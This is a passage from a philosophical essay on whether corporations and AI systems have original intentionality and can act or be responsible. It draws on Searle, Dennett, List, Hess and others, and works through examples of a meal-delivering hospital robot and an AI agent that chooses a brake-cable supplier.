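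The proposal fits Brandom's account of conversation as scorekeeping, and it explains why a customer who falls ill after the model on a bakery's website gives her wrong information will complain to the bakery. But answerability seems a better test of whether a system can make commitments than of whether its states are about anything. The dog that digs for its buried bone is not answerable for anything, yet its state seems to be about the bone without anyone giving it that content. If that is right, a trained system's states could also have original intentionality, even though nobody can hold the system to what it claims.

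## Whether acting requires original intentionality

According to premise 3, the states of companies and machines have only derived intentionality. To conclude from this that companies and machines do not act, critics of corporate and machine agency also need premise 2, that acting requires beliefs and intentions with original intentionality. They rarely argue for premise 2, though there is a case for it.

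### Reasons of one's own

A farmer hangs a sign saying "Please send me to the mill" around his donkey's neck and lets the donkey loose. Whenever it wanders off the road, someone reads the sign and turns it round, and eventually it reaches the mill. What the sign means helps to explain the journey. But it is not the donkey's reason for going anywhere, because the sign means nothing to the donkey. A defender of premise 2 can generalize from such cases:

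1. To act is to do something for a reason of one's own.
2. A state can give an agent such a reason only if it has content for that agent.
3. A state with derived intentionality has content only for the people who use or interpret it.
4. So a state with derived intentionality cannot give the thing that has it a reason to act.

Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, similarly holds that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever manipulates them. He therefore denies that computers deal with numerical information in the true sense. A calculator that adds 30 and 12 does the same thing whether the numbers are prices or temperatures, and neither has any relevance for it.

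Step 3 assumes that whoever gives a state its content is also the only one who can use it. The donkey's sign has an effect only through people who read it. But when Dennett's vending machine accepts a coin, nobody reads the state of its coin detector. The owners' purposes give that state its meaning, but the state itself makes the machine accept the coin. The defender has to explain why a state that controls the machine in this way does not give it a reason.

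One explanation is that the meaning of the machine's state makes no difference to what it does. After the move to Panama, the detector's state meant something new, but the machine accepted the same coins as before. A reason ought to affect what an agent does, and here only the physical state seems to matter. But many philosophers think that the content of a person's beliefs also depends partly on history and surroundings. If Jones lived for years among schmorses, the animals that look just like horses, his thoughts might gradually come to be about schmorses while his behavior stayed the same. On those theories, the argument would exclude too much, because it would imply that many of Jones's beliefs are not his reasons either. So it suits only people who, like Searle, think that content depends entirely on what is in the head.

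A less demanding requirement is that a state must control behaviour *because* of what it is about. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when a tone signals food. The rat's inner state came to control its pressing because that state was correlated with food, so what the state is about helps to explain what the rat does. An engineer could install a similar state in a machine, and it too would control the machine because of what it indicates. But this would be because the engineer understood what the state indicates, and a defender of premise 2 can say that the reason was the engineer's.

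Step 1 is also open to doubt. Philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model of agency, and Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms. A crab does something when it pulls its claw away from a hot stone but not when a wave swings its claw, and we can draw this distinction without crediting the crab with reasons. The defender could reply that the crab's states have some simple original intentionality, or could restrict premise 2 to *intentional* action. The conclusion would then be only that companies and machines do not act intentionally, which would still matter to anyone who accuses a company of deliberately deceiving its customers.

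### Three conditions for agency

Other accounts of agency do not mention reasons of one's own. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says that an intentional agent is an entity in an environment that meets at least three conditions:

- Its representational states serve as beliefs, by encoding how it takes the world to be.
- Its motivational states serve as desires or goals, by encoding what it is aiming for.
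- It can act on its surroundings under the guidance of both, pursuing its goals in the light of its beliefs.

List's example of an action is going to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. He thinks animals, robots and organized groups can also meet the conditions for agency, though being a moral agent requires more.

The conditions do not specify what gives a state its content. Someone who thinks derived content is enough can say that a computer's record of the temperature encodes how warm the room is. Searle could accept all three conditions and say that the computer fails the first, since in his view its record encodes something only for an observer. Because the definition is neutral about the source of content, it cannot refute premise 2.

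### What explanations of behaviour need

List also argues that group agents are real, as follows:

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organized groups behave without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If explaining a thing's behaviour requires us to ascribe some property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has that property.
3. So we have a provisional justification for believing that these groups really have intentional agency.

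He supports step 1 by pointing out that economists apply rational-actor models to firms, and that scholars of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. He suggests that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. The argument does not extend to pedestrians on a street, since treating them as one agent explains nothing, or to workers on strike, because the individual workers remain the agents even if they share an aim.

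Step 2 reflects how people reason in science. Physicists believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them. But scientists also use descriptions they know to be false. Engineers, for example, treat water as a continuous fluid when they calculate how it flows through a pipe, although it consists of separate molecules. Rational-actor models of firms may likewise be useful but false. List can reply that there is independent evidence for molecules, and that he calls the justification provisional to allow for special reasons for doubt. But a critic will say that a firm's lack of consciousness, or the derived content of its records, is such a reason. The critic therefore has to answer the argument, but it does not settle the matter.

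The argument does not depend on where content comes from. Suppose an airline cuts its fares whenever its forecasting department records a fall in demand, and a rival predicts the cuts by assuming that the airline believes demand is falling and wants to fill its seats. The prediction works only if the record is about demand and guides the fares. It would work equally well if the record got its content from the analysts who read it or from its links to ticket sales. So if the argument succeeds, it counts against calling the airline's belief a mere metaphor, but the belief's content could still be derived.

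This still gives some reason to doubt premise 2. If people can explain what the airline does without knowing where its records get their content, the critic has to say what their explanation leaves out. The critic's best answer is that it leaves out the analysts and managers whose reasons these are. That answer is less convincing when no individual's reasons account for the company's conduct, as in the case where a technician, an inspector and a payroll clerk together began to correct their company's judgment.

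### The intentional-stance test

Dennett's test for agency is not neutral in this way. We take the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true. A volcano fails the test because we can predict it better from physical causes. People and complex animals pass, and List reports that theorists of group agency say the same of firms. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" by this method is an intentional system by definition, so there is no further question about whether its content is original. A system with wholly derived content can therefore pass, which contradicts premise 2. Dennett accepts this result because he thinks human intentionality is derived too, but a follower of Searle will reject the definition.

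The word "voluminously" seems to exclude simple devices such as coin-operated machines. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* argues that a creature that wanted a coin would do whatever it thought would bring it one, so it would behave differently if its beliefs changed. Nothing like this, the article argues, is true of Block's drinks machine or Dennett's vending machine. If the article is right, the coin detector shows how content can depend on owners but is a poor test of premise 2, because it does too little to count as an agent even if its content were original.

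### Experience as the source of content

Searle uses his connection principle to tie original intentionality to consciousness. The phenomenal intentionality thesis, defended by Terence Horgan and John Tienson among others, links the two more directly. It holds that some states are about things solely because of what it is like to be in them. When Nadia looks at a red cup, it seems to her that there is a red cup in front of her. Imagine someone who has had exactly the same experiences as Nadia since birth because a computer fed them to her brain. It also seems to her that there is a red cup in front of her, but she is wrong. Defenders conclude that the experience alone determines what would make it correct. Nobody has to interpret it, so its intentionality is original.

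The thesis alone does not count against the agency of companies or machines, because a state might also get original intentionality in some other way. The objection needs the stronger thesis that experience is the *only* source of original intentionality and that all other content depends on it. If that is true and companies have no experiences, their records can be about something only because conscious people interpret them.

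Ordinary beliefs are a problem for the stronger version. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) gives the example of Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country. There is nothing it is like for her to believe this, and she may not even be aware of the belief, but she relies on it when she takes her passport to Zurich. Desires and intentions can be like this too. Thea may want a marker to write on a whiteboard, yet have no feeling of wanting it. Semler adds that none of the most popular theories of belief requires consciousness, whether they identify beliefs with inner representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles.

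A defender can reply that Kaitlyn's belief is about Switzerland because she *could* think about it consciously. This meets the requirement in Leffler's *Zombies Incorporated* that the owner of a mental state be able to experience it, even if they never do. Examples like Kaitlyn's cannot show what a being without experiences could believe, because everyone in them is conscious. The appeal to popular theories of belief also will not persuade someone who rejects them all.

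But the reply weakens the case for premise 2. Kaitlyn's belief guides her packing without being conscious, and the fact that it could have been conscious doesn't help get the passport into her bag. If a reason has to help explain what an agent does, as the case for premise 2 assumed, it is odd for this unused capacity to make the difference between acting and merely behaving. The defender might say that the capacity determines what the belief is about, and so what she is packing for, but would then have to show that nothing else could determine it. Kaitlyn's years of reading maps, buying tickets and talking to Swiss people seem at least as good a candidate.

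### Mimicking agents and acting on principle

Leffler argues from ethics that corporations are not what he calls standard agents, meaning agents with the same type of psychology and mental states as human beings. His reason is that we owe standard agents an important kind of moral concern that we do not owe corporations.

In one of Leffler's examples, a president has to settle a pay dispute. Her advisers tell her that a pay rise would satisfy the workers' desires exactly as much as refusing it would satisfy the companies' desire to invest, and that nothing else important depends on her choice. Leffler thinks the workers' desires obviously matter more. He also thinks we may shut down or break up a coal company that pollutes too much and spreads misinformation about the climate, although killing or mutilating a person who had done as much damage would be far too harsh.

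He argues that this is because corporations have no experiences. They resemble what philosophers call zombies, imaginary beings with the functional equivalent of a human mind but no consciousness. He thinks a mental state must be one its owner could experience, so he concludes that corporations have no mental states and only mimic real agents.

The moral examples give little support to this last step. A being that felt nothing might still act, even if it deserved less concern than a person, and a being that felt pain might deserve concern even if it could not act. Leffler allows that a company's functional organization captures the rudiments of an important form of agency. He rules out real agency because he holds that mental states must be open to experience, and he relies on other philosophers' arguments for that claim, especially Thomas Nagel's.

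Kendy Hess takes the opposite view of companies. In *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018), she argues that firms can be moral agents in Immanuel Kant's sense without being conscious. She considers three increasingly demanding accounts of what this requires, and concludes that firms can meet them all:

- A firm can act on principles that everyone could follow, and treat humanity as an end in itself. It might refuse to pay bribes, for example, because a market in which everyone paid them would not work.
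- It can give itself such principles, treat its own "humanity" as an end, and act out of respect for the moral law.
- Where necessary, it can draw on insights that come from empathy, which a firm could presumably get from its employees.

If Hess is right, a firm can act without being conscious. Premise 2 could still be true, because the firm's states might have original intentionality that does not depend on experience. Her view conflicts with premise 2 only if the states of such a firm have derived content.

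In practice, Leffler is closer to Hess than the word "zombie" suggests. He says his arguments leave it mostly open whether corporations can be moral agents, since functional equivalents of the necessary abilities might make them fit for praise and blame. Even where a company lacks those abilities, he thinks we have good reason to blame it as a kind of bluff, as parents blame a child for eating a sweet she could not resist, hoping she will behave better next time. They still disagree about whether a firm that refuses a bribe on principle really acts or only mimics acting. The firm lacks conscious experience, which may well affect how we should treat it, but it is harder to see how that affects whether the firm refused the bribe.

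Companies are an awkward test of whether acting requires consciousness because, as Semler notes, they have conscious members. Someone who thinks consciousness is necessary can say that the members supply it.

### A robot that delivers hospital meals

This complication does not arise with a machine. Suppose a robot delivers meals in a hospital. An entry in its memory pairs bed 4 with the letter D, so the robot looks for a tray with a D sticker and takes it to bed 4. If the nearest kitchen has no D trays left, it tries another, and if a corridor is blocked, it finds a different route. The staff have decided that D means "no dairy", but nothing in the robot connects the letter with milk. If they changed D to mean "vegetarian" and labelled the trays accordingly, the robot would behave as before. Assume, for the sake of argument, that the robot's map and all its other states also have only derived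 content.

The robot varies what it does to get the same result, as the drinks machine does not. A nurse can predict its movements by supposing that it wants a dairy-free tray for bed 4 and believes that the nearest kitchen has run out. If we apply to the robot what Leffler and Hess hold about companies, the various views describe its delivery as follows:

| View | What the delivery is |
|---|---|
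| Premise 2 | A movement by which the staff carry out their own action |
| List's three conditions | An action, if derived content is enough for a state to encode something |
| The intentional-stance test | An action, explained by simple but real beliefs and desires |
| Leffler's view | A mimicry of action, with the rudiments of agency |
| Semler's view | Possibly an action, since a lack of experience does not rule it out |
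| Hess's view | Possibly an action, but not a moral one unless the robot can act on principles of its own |

Premise 2 seems right about the dairy. Dairy products have only influenced the robot through people who knew what D meant. If the patient in bed 4 gets cheese because someone put the sticker on the wrong tray, the robot has not misjudged what contains milk, because it never made a judgment about milk. The staff, not the robot, were keeping dairy away from the patient.

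But the robot also searches for trays with D stickers, whatever the staff take D to mean. Its search depends on a link between its memory and the stickers, and that link would still guide it if everyone forgot the code. This makes it hard to maintain that *all* of its states have only derived content. A critic can insist that the link is merely causal and has no content of its own. The robot would then search from kitchen to kitchen without any state that was about trays, except as the staff interpret it, and the critic would have to explain why such a flexible search is not something the robot does.

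Davidson points out that one event can have several descriptions. If we say "the robot kept dairy away from the patient", we credit the robot with acting on a content that only the staff supply. We don't do this if we say "the robot fetched a tray with a D sticker". Premise 2 gives us a reason to reject the first description if it means that the robot kept dairy away intentionally. To reject the second as well, the critic needs an argument about what the robot itself responds to.

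## Whether corporations and AI systems must get the same verdict

Premise 3 of the objection covers both corporations and machines, but critics support it differently for each. Their arguments about machines appeal mostly to programs, designers and the lack of consciousness, while their arguments about corporations appeal to public acceptance, legal roles and the people who do the work. One set of arguments could therefore succeed while the other fails.

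### Four possible verdicts

Each verdict combines a general claim about what original intentionality requires with a factual claim about which things meet the requirement.

1. **Both can have it.** This follows if a state's content depends on what the state does within a system, whatever the system consists of, and if some companies and some AI systems have states that do the right things.
2. **Neither has it.** This follows if content requires consciousness and neither companies nor AI systems are conscious.
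3. **Only corporations can have it.** This follows if content requires taking part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, and if companies can answer for their claims but AI systems cannot.
4. **Only AI systems can have it.** This follows if a state has content of its own only when selection or learning gave it a function, and if AI training does this but people supply the content of everything a company records.

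The general claims alone do not settle the verdict. To rule out companies, someone who ties content to consciousness still has to show that no company is conscious, which Schwitzgebel doubts for very large groups. Searle allows that people might one day build a conscious machine, and that machine could have original intentionality even if no company did. The verdicts also concern whether *some* companies or AI systems can have original intentionality. A registered company with no staff and a pocket calculator would both fail on nearly any theory.

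### The case for parity

List gives the fullest case for treating corporations and AI systems alike. He thinks brains, electronic circuits and organizations of people can all serve as the "hardware" of an agent that meets his three conditions. He therefore suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, one whose hardware is social. He borrows Rohit Parikh's term "social software" for procedures such as voting systems, understood as computations that a society carries out. Companies and AI systems both combine information from several sources, and have to keep their beliefs consistent and revise them when the evidence changes.

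The usual tests for agency are similar too. Turing asked whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's. List expects anything that passes Dennett's intentional-stance test to do well on a suitable version of Turing's, and vice versa. But he treats success as evidence of agency, not as what agency is.

The similarity can also support an argument from consistency. In *Artificial agents among us*, Laukyte (2017) points out that the law already gives rights to group agents, which are not human either. If group agents have these rights because they are rational, interact with others, and qualify for responsibility and personhood, then an artificial agent that meets the same conditions should have similar rights. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) asks whether the best explanation of a system treats it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control its actions.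 It describes group agents and AI systems as "two different examples of a similar phenomenon".

A consistent verdict could just as easily be negative, since someone who considers corporate belief a fiction can say the same of machine belief for the same reasons. Laukyte also relies on Dennett's phrase "as if", and says that we can judge an agent's conduct rational without ascribing mental states to it. This may be enough for legal rights, but Searle could accept it and still say that neither corporations nor AI systems have beliefs.

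List claims that group agents really have beliefs and goals, but his definition leaves open where their content comes from. A drawing and a photograph of a street may both be accurate, but the drawing is accurate because of what the artist saw and believed, whereas the photograph would have shown a parked van even if the photographer had not noticed it. Likewise, a company's record and an AI system's internal state might both count as representations, but perhaps only the company's record depends on what somebody thinks.

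### Denying responsibility to both

Parity also has supporters who deny that either corporations or AI systems can be morally responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä's *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) adapts arguments about groups to conclude that robots cannot be morally responsible, and List cites it as an argument against the responsibility of collectives as well.

Hakli and Mäkelä's earlier paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), shows that the two denials rest on different grounds. They argue that people create a group for some purpose, which becomes the core of the group's values. The group can then act only through its members' intentional actions, which the members control. A group may hold a view that no member shares, as the workers did about their pay rise, but the members chose a procedure that would produce such views. They conclude that it would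 be unfair to hold the group responsible in its own right.

They admit that this argument does not fully apply to robots, because a robot can eventually act without anyone's continuous control. For robots they turn to the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that whether a person is autonomous depends on how she acquired her values. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, until their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth enjoys her new life and would endorse it if she thought it over, as Ann would. Mele says that only Ann is autonomous.

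Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering a robot's values is more like brainwashing Beth than like bringing up a child. They think learning does not change this, because a robot needs some goal before it can learn anything. Engineers supply that goal, for instance as a reward function (a rule for scoring the robot's results), and the robot cannot get rid of it. This does not fit all trained systems, because the reward function is often part of the training procedure, and the finished system may not represent or pursue it.

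Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right, their argument shows nothing about original intentionality. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build robots with consciousness, emotions and thoughts about their own thoughts. Beth's case shows why they can grant this without weakening their argument. The brainwashing took away her autonomy, but her thoughts about philosophy are still about philosophy, and nobody has to interpret them for her.

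### Made of agents and acting through them

Several writers have used corporate responsibility as a model for the responsibility of AI systems. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that the model is useless because corporations, unlike AI systems, consist of agents and act through them.

Bhargava and Velasquez illustrate the difference with a racist programmer who writes software for approving mortgages. If he later gives up his racist beliefs, the software goes on turning down the same applicants. They say that if all the members of a racist organization gave up their racist beliefs, the organization would change too, because its members would begin to remove its racist policies. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because a bank whose staff had all reformed might keep an old rule against lending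 in certain districts if nobody remembered the reason for it. Still, the bank's staff apply the rule every day and may come to see what it does, whereas the software can run without anyone who might notice its effects.

Bhargava and Velasquez then argue that a company is hardly ever to blame for a bad act, whether or not its members are:

- If the members who carried out the act are responsible for it, the company has an excuse. It could not refuse what they made it do, any more than a man could refuse if a neuroscientist had tampered with his brain to make him commit a crime.
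- If no member is responsible, it does not follow that the company is, even if it intended the result. Suppose a Mafia boss plans to kill a rival at a wedding. Before he can act, his toddler picks up what he thinks is a toy gun and shoots the man. The boss wanted this death but did not murder anyone, because his intention did not bring it about. A defender of corporate responsibility must likewise show that the company's intention led its members to act, and led them in the right way.

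An AI system faces neither problem, since it does not act through other agents. Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that anyone defending the responsibility of AI systems should do so directly, and they leave open whether this would succeed.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also starts from the fact that companies have human members, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He compares designing an artificial agent to secretly manipulating a person, because the designer decides what the agent will want. This would excuse both companies and machines from responsibility, except that a company's members have free will that its design does not control. For example, directors who come to care about pollution can revise the company's founding documents. A machine's developers can revise the machine too, but they are not parts of it, so their freedom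 does not count as the machine's. Courtenage therefore holds that companies can be responsible but machines cannot, except possibly those whose goals are very loosely specified.

Bhargava and Velasquez treat a company's members as though they controlled it from outside, like the neuroscientist, while Courtenage treats the members' freedom as the company's own. Courtenage's view describes the directors better, since they are parts of the company, but it makes the company's freedom depend entirely on theirs.

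None of this decides who has original intentionality. Bhargava and Velasquez grant, for the sake of argument, that companies have beliefs and intentions, and Courtenage grants intentional states to both companies and machines. Legal responsibility is even less closely tied to original intentionality, since people can impose it on things that are not morally responsible for anything. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that courts have attributed crimes to pigs, rats and beetles. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) accordingly discusses collective, legal and moral agency separately, and treats the corporation as the standard case of collective and legal agency combined.

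List concedes that people *constitute* a group agent but usually only *cause* an AI system to exist and run. A group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes, so he needs the impossibility theorem to show that the group's attitudes are not simply theirs. He thinks AI systems don't raise this worry, because no human being's attitudes fix their states. This difference carries over to content. A critic of corporate belief can point to people inside the company who understand its records, but a critic of machine belief has to look elsewhere for the source of the content.

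### One purchase, made twice

Suppose a bicycle maker has to choose between two suppliers of brake cables, Alder and Birch. Its purchasing committee consists of Ines, Jon and Kaya. They study the suppliers' past deliveries, write in the minutes that Alder delivers on time, and order from Alder.

In a second version, an AI agent (here, a trained system that can look up records and place orders) makes the same choice from the same records. Its developers trained it on thousands of simulated purchases and rewarded it when the goods arrived by the agreed date. Assume that one of its internal states is high for suppliers who usually deliver on time, and this state leads it to pick Alder. In both versions, Alder has just closed a factory, and the cables arrive three weeks late.

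| Question | Purchasing committee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Do its parts have minds? | Yes, its three members do | No |
| Would it last if people stopped accepting it? | No, though its members would | Yes, but its orders would not bind the firm |
| Who sets its standard of error? | The firm for its purchases, the members for the words in its minutes | The firm for its purchases, perhaps training for its internal state |
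| Does it have a history of selection or learning? | Its members do, but people chose most of its rules | Yes, its training |
| Can others call it to account? | Yes, through its members and the firm | Only partly, since it can answer questions but the firm pays |

We can see which differences matter by imagining Ines as the firm's only buyer. If her beliefs are plainly her own, no feature she has can show that a belief has only derived content.

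A critic can easily explain what the minutes are about by appealing to the members' minds. "Alder delivers on time" is about deliveries because Ines, Jon and Kaya mean that by it. No part of the AI agent understands the agent's internal state, so the critic can't explain that state's content in the same way. This difference bears on original intentionality, but it removes only one way of explaining the state's content as borrowed, and Searle can still say that the state has no content at all.

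The members' minds also matter for responsibility, because the members can be blamed. List considers the worry that an organization responds to moral reasons only because its members do, so an AI system, which has no members, would lack this ability. He replies that other mechanisms could provide it. He may be right, but the critic's account of the committee still stands. If Ines reads Birch's complaint and sees that it is fair, her understanding is still the obvious source of the committee's response.

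If everyone in the firm stopped recognizing the committee, it would cease to exist, leaving only three people who know a lot about brake cables. The AI agent would still run and still favour Alder, although its message to Alder would no longer count as an order from the firm. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes the old dispute over whether a corporation exists only by the will of the state or gains some reality of its own. Nobody has a parallel dispute about whether a computer exists. But, as with the bakery founded by declaration, what a thing needs to exist does not determine what its states are about. Acceptance does matter to legal responsibility, since Alder needs to know whom it can sue. If Ines lost her job as buyer, her orders would not bind the firm either, but her beliefs about Alder would be unaffected.

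The standard of error is the most revealing point, provided we distinguish a bad purchase from a false belief. The firm decides what counts as a bad purchase. If it cared only about price, buying cables that arrived late might not count as one. This holds whether the buyer is the committee, the AI agent or Ines on her own. Ines's employer sets her targets, but nobody would conclude from this that her belief about Alder has derived content. The firm's power over the AI agent's targets likewise does not show that the agent's states have derived content.

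The corporation and the AI agent may differ in what makes their beliefs false. Suppose the members agree to call a delivery "on time" if it comes within a month of the agreed date. The sentence in the minutes, read with the new definition, is now true of the late cables, although its wording is the same. The AI agent's internal state, however, came to guide the agent's choices because it correlated with goods arriving by the agreed date. If that history determines what the state is about, the state is still wrong about Alder, whatever the staff mean by "on time". If the firm told the agent about the new definition, the agent might use it in its reports. Ines might do the same, and following her employer's definition would not make her beliefs derived.

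This difference bears directly on original intentionality, but it does not separate all companies from all AI systems. The bakery's routine for ordering flour may be as independent of anyone's interpretation as the agent's internal state is. If an AI system only prints a score that bank staff interpret as they like, the score may depend on its readers for its meaning as much as the minutes do.

A history of selection or learning matters to original intentionality only on theories such as teleosemantics. On those theories, training can give an AI agent's state a function, as it can give a system aims. A committee's rules usually get their functions from people who chose them for a purpose. Similarly, a bakery manager might keep an ordering rule because she sees that it tracks demand.

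History affects responsibility differently from belief. On a teleosemantic view, training may give the AI agent a belief about Alder, but Hakli and Mäkelä hold that this kind of engineered history makes the agent unfit for blame. Both could be right, in which case the agent would be mistaken about Alder but not at fault for choosing it.

When Birch complains that it lost the contract unfairly, the members can explain their decision, and the firm can change its policy or offer compensation. The AI agent can produce an explanation and may change its recommendation when someone tells it about the closed factory, but it has nothing to pay compensation with. Bhargava and Velasquez ask what it would mean to punish a self-driving car for a fatal crash, and whether we should program a virus into it. When a court punishes a company, people feel the punishment, usually the shareholders.

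List suggests that regulators should allow AI systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on the responsibility. Appointing a representative would change who pays for the late cables but nothing in the AI agent, so this kind of accountability bears only on responsibility. Brandom would make an exception for answering questions and withdrawing claims, because he thinks these help give a claim its content. Even on his view, it would matter whether Birch treated the agent as having made a claim, but not who paid to settle the dispute.

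### When the firm delegates the choice

Researchers have recently begun to study what happens when AI systems join organizations. *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a 2025 workshop held in Oxford by the Institute for Ethics in AI, covered the analogy between AI systems and group agents, and whether AI systems could be members of group agents.

Suppose the bicycle maker abolishes its purchasing committee and adopts a rule that the AI agent's choice of supplier counts as the firm's choice. The agent picks Alder, so the firm has chosen Alder. No human has compared the two suppliers or believes that Alder is reliable. Ludwig, who traces a company's intentions to people in roles, can say that the directors intend the firm to buy from whichever supplier the agent selects. That explains the purchase, but it doesn't give the firm a belief about Alder.

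If the firm has such a belief, the obvious place to look for it is the AI agent's internal state and its effects on what the firm does. This makes it hard to maintain that *only* corporations have original intentionality, at least for this firm and this belief. If the agent's state is not about deliveries, nothing else in the firm seems to be until somebody reads a report. A defender of the third verdict would have to find the belief in the wider organization, for example in how the accounts department blocks further orders after the warehouse reports late deliveries.

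Even if the agent's state has original content, it is unclear whether the firm also has the belief. The agent may now be part of the firm, so that the belief belongs to both, or the firm may merely rely on the agent's belief, as it would rely on Ines if she were its only buyer. Reliance seems the better description when a single system makes the whole decision. Shared belief becomes more plausible if the agent's state is only one of many that together determine what the firm buys.

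Delegation raises a separate problem about blame. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* warns that assigning responsibility only to individuals can miss the collective nature of a wrong, since each person's share may be small. Hakli and Mäkelä argue in their 2019 article that adding a robot to a group does not help. If robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot share responsibility in a mixed group either.

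A similar question arises when a person works with an AI system. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues treat the person and the AI as one coupled system and argue that the technology can either strengthen or weaken the person's moral agency. Ines might use the agent to find a supplier's safety record that she would otherwise have missed. She might also approve its recommendations with a click and no longer know why the firm buys what it buys. In either case, her responsibility changes with what she knows and controls, and it can change even if what the agent's states are about does not.

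Delegation could go much further, as in the "A-corps" that *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses, which are companies with AI managers and lower-level AI "employees". The paper predicts that an A-corp's goals will generally match those of its senior AI managers, even if the employees do not always share them. Such a company would be an AI system that consists of agents and acts through them, so Bhargava and Velasquez's contrast would not apply to it. It would be hard to establish whether the company was itself an agent, in addition to the systems that ran it, because existing approaches offer no general criteria for identifying collective agents, according to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). The company would also have no human workers, so a critic who holds that a company's content derives from the people who work for it would have to say whether the AI employees had any content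 from which the company's could derive.
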